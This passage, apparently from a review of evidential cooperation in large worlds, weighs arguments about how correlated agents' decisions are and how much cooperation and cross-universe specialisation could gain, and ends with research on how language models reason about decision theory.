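If DiGiovanni is right about the correlation, agents with square-root returns would gain almost nothing by cooperating. Even under Finnveden's guess of one third, the gain falls to 1.4%. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only when returns diminish quickly or when agents can help one another while giving up very little.

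Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for a similar conclusion in more detail. He wrote it in 2023, no longer stands by all of it and thinks DiGiovanni makes the case better. Buhler argues that two agents' choices are linked only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and receive similar evidence. He thinks such links are fragile, because even a person's mood can affect how they respond to an argument. When the links exist, he argues, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also tends to produce similar values.

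He asks us to imagine a woman called Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is surely more closely linked to the one she would have made before lunch than to that of a random agent elsewhere in the universe. This is true of individual agents, but near-copies of Alice are extremely rare, and agents who merely resemble her could be far more numerous. If each of these were only a billionth as closely linked to her as a near-copy, but there were a trillion of them for every near-copy, together they would matter a thousand times more.

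The more relevant comparison is between two strangers on other planets, one of whom shares Alice's values. Neither has a common origin with her, so Buhler's argument gives less reason to expect a large difference between them. Values and ways of reasoning might still be correlated, for instance if similar environments shape both. Oesterheld doubts this because an agent that follows EDT can have almost any goals. Buhler replies that accepting the same decision theory is not enough to link two agents' choices. Soto's argument suggests that there may be no fact that would settle the question.

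Treutlein's wager on strong correlations doesn't obviously help here. A commenter on Finnveden's post points out that the agents that count under the wager could still share our values, in which case accepting the wager would mean pursuing our own goals.

Buhler's other objection is that, however strong the correlation, Alice has to know what agents with different values want in order to cooperate with them. He thinks the values of the particular agents she is linked to are almost impossible to predict, so she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld's advice partly avoids this problem, because moral reflection and peaceful cooperation would help agents with many different goals. But many people already favour these things, so the advice barely changes what they do.

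### Larger gains from specialisation

Weak correlations matter less if the gains from cooperating are very large, and Stein-Perlman (2026) argues in *Universes can specialize* that these gains could be. Other universes may have different laws of physics, and some may be far better than ours at producing what we value. Each universe should then make whatever it is comparatively best at making, given what cooperators everywhere want. Suppose our decisions are a tenth as correlated with those of agents who have different values as with those of agents who share ours, and that the agents with different values make up a third of the total. A simple exchange is then worthwhile if each unit given up produces more than 20 units for the other side. That threshold doesn't seem especially high for exchanges between universes with different physics.

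However, Stein-Perlman expects civilisations with advanced technology to find out what others value by simulating other universes. We can't do that, so the argument is a better reason to expect cooperation in the far future than to change our priorities now. The argument also works only if values differ, and one commenter suspects that most minds end up wanting similar things, which would leave little to trade.

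Emery Cooper, who also works on ECL, told Stein-Perlman that strong specialisation seems plausible but that shared projects will also matter a lot. Many values concern groups of complex minds, so a single society might satisfy several of them. Agents who combined their goals in this way would need less precise information about which agents hold which values.

CLR published much of the early work on ECL, but its *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities. DiGiovanni still thinks his criticism basically holds up, but considers other questions more important.

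Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen have turned to studying how AI systems reason about such problems. Their funding proposal, *Acausal safety*, argues that this work is urgent because an agent that follows CDT will want its successors to follow CDT too, so an early leaning towards CDT could become permanent. They have built a test of how well language models understand decision theory and, more recently, a dataset to measure how well the models reason about questions that have no answer key. If our successors are to decide how much to give to distant values, as Oesterheld recommends, they will need to understand decision theory and reason well about questions of this kind.
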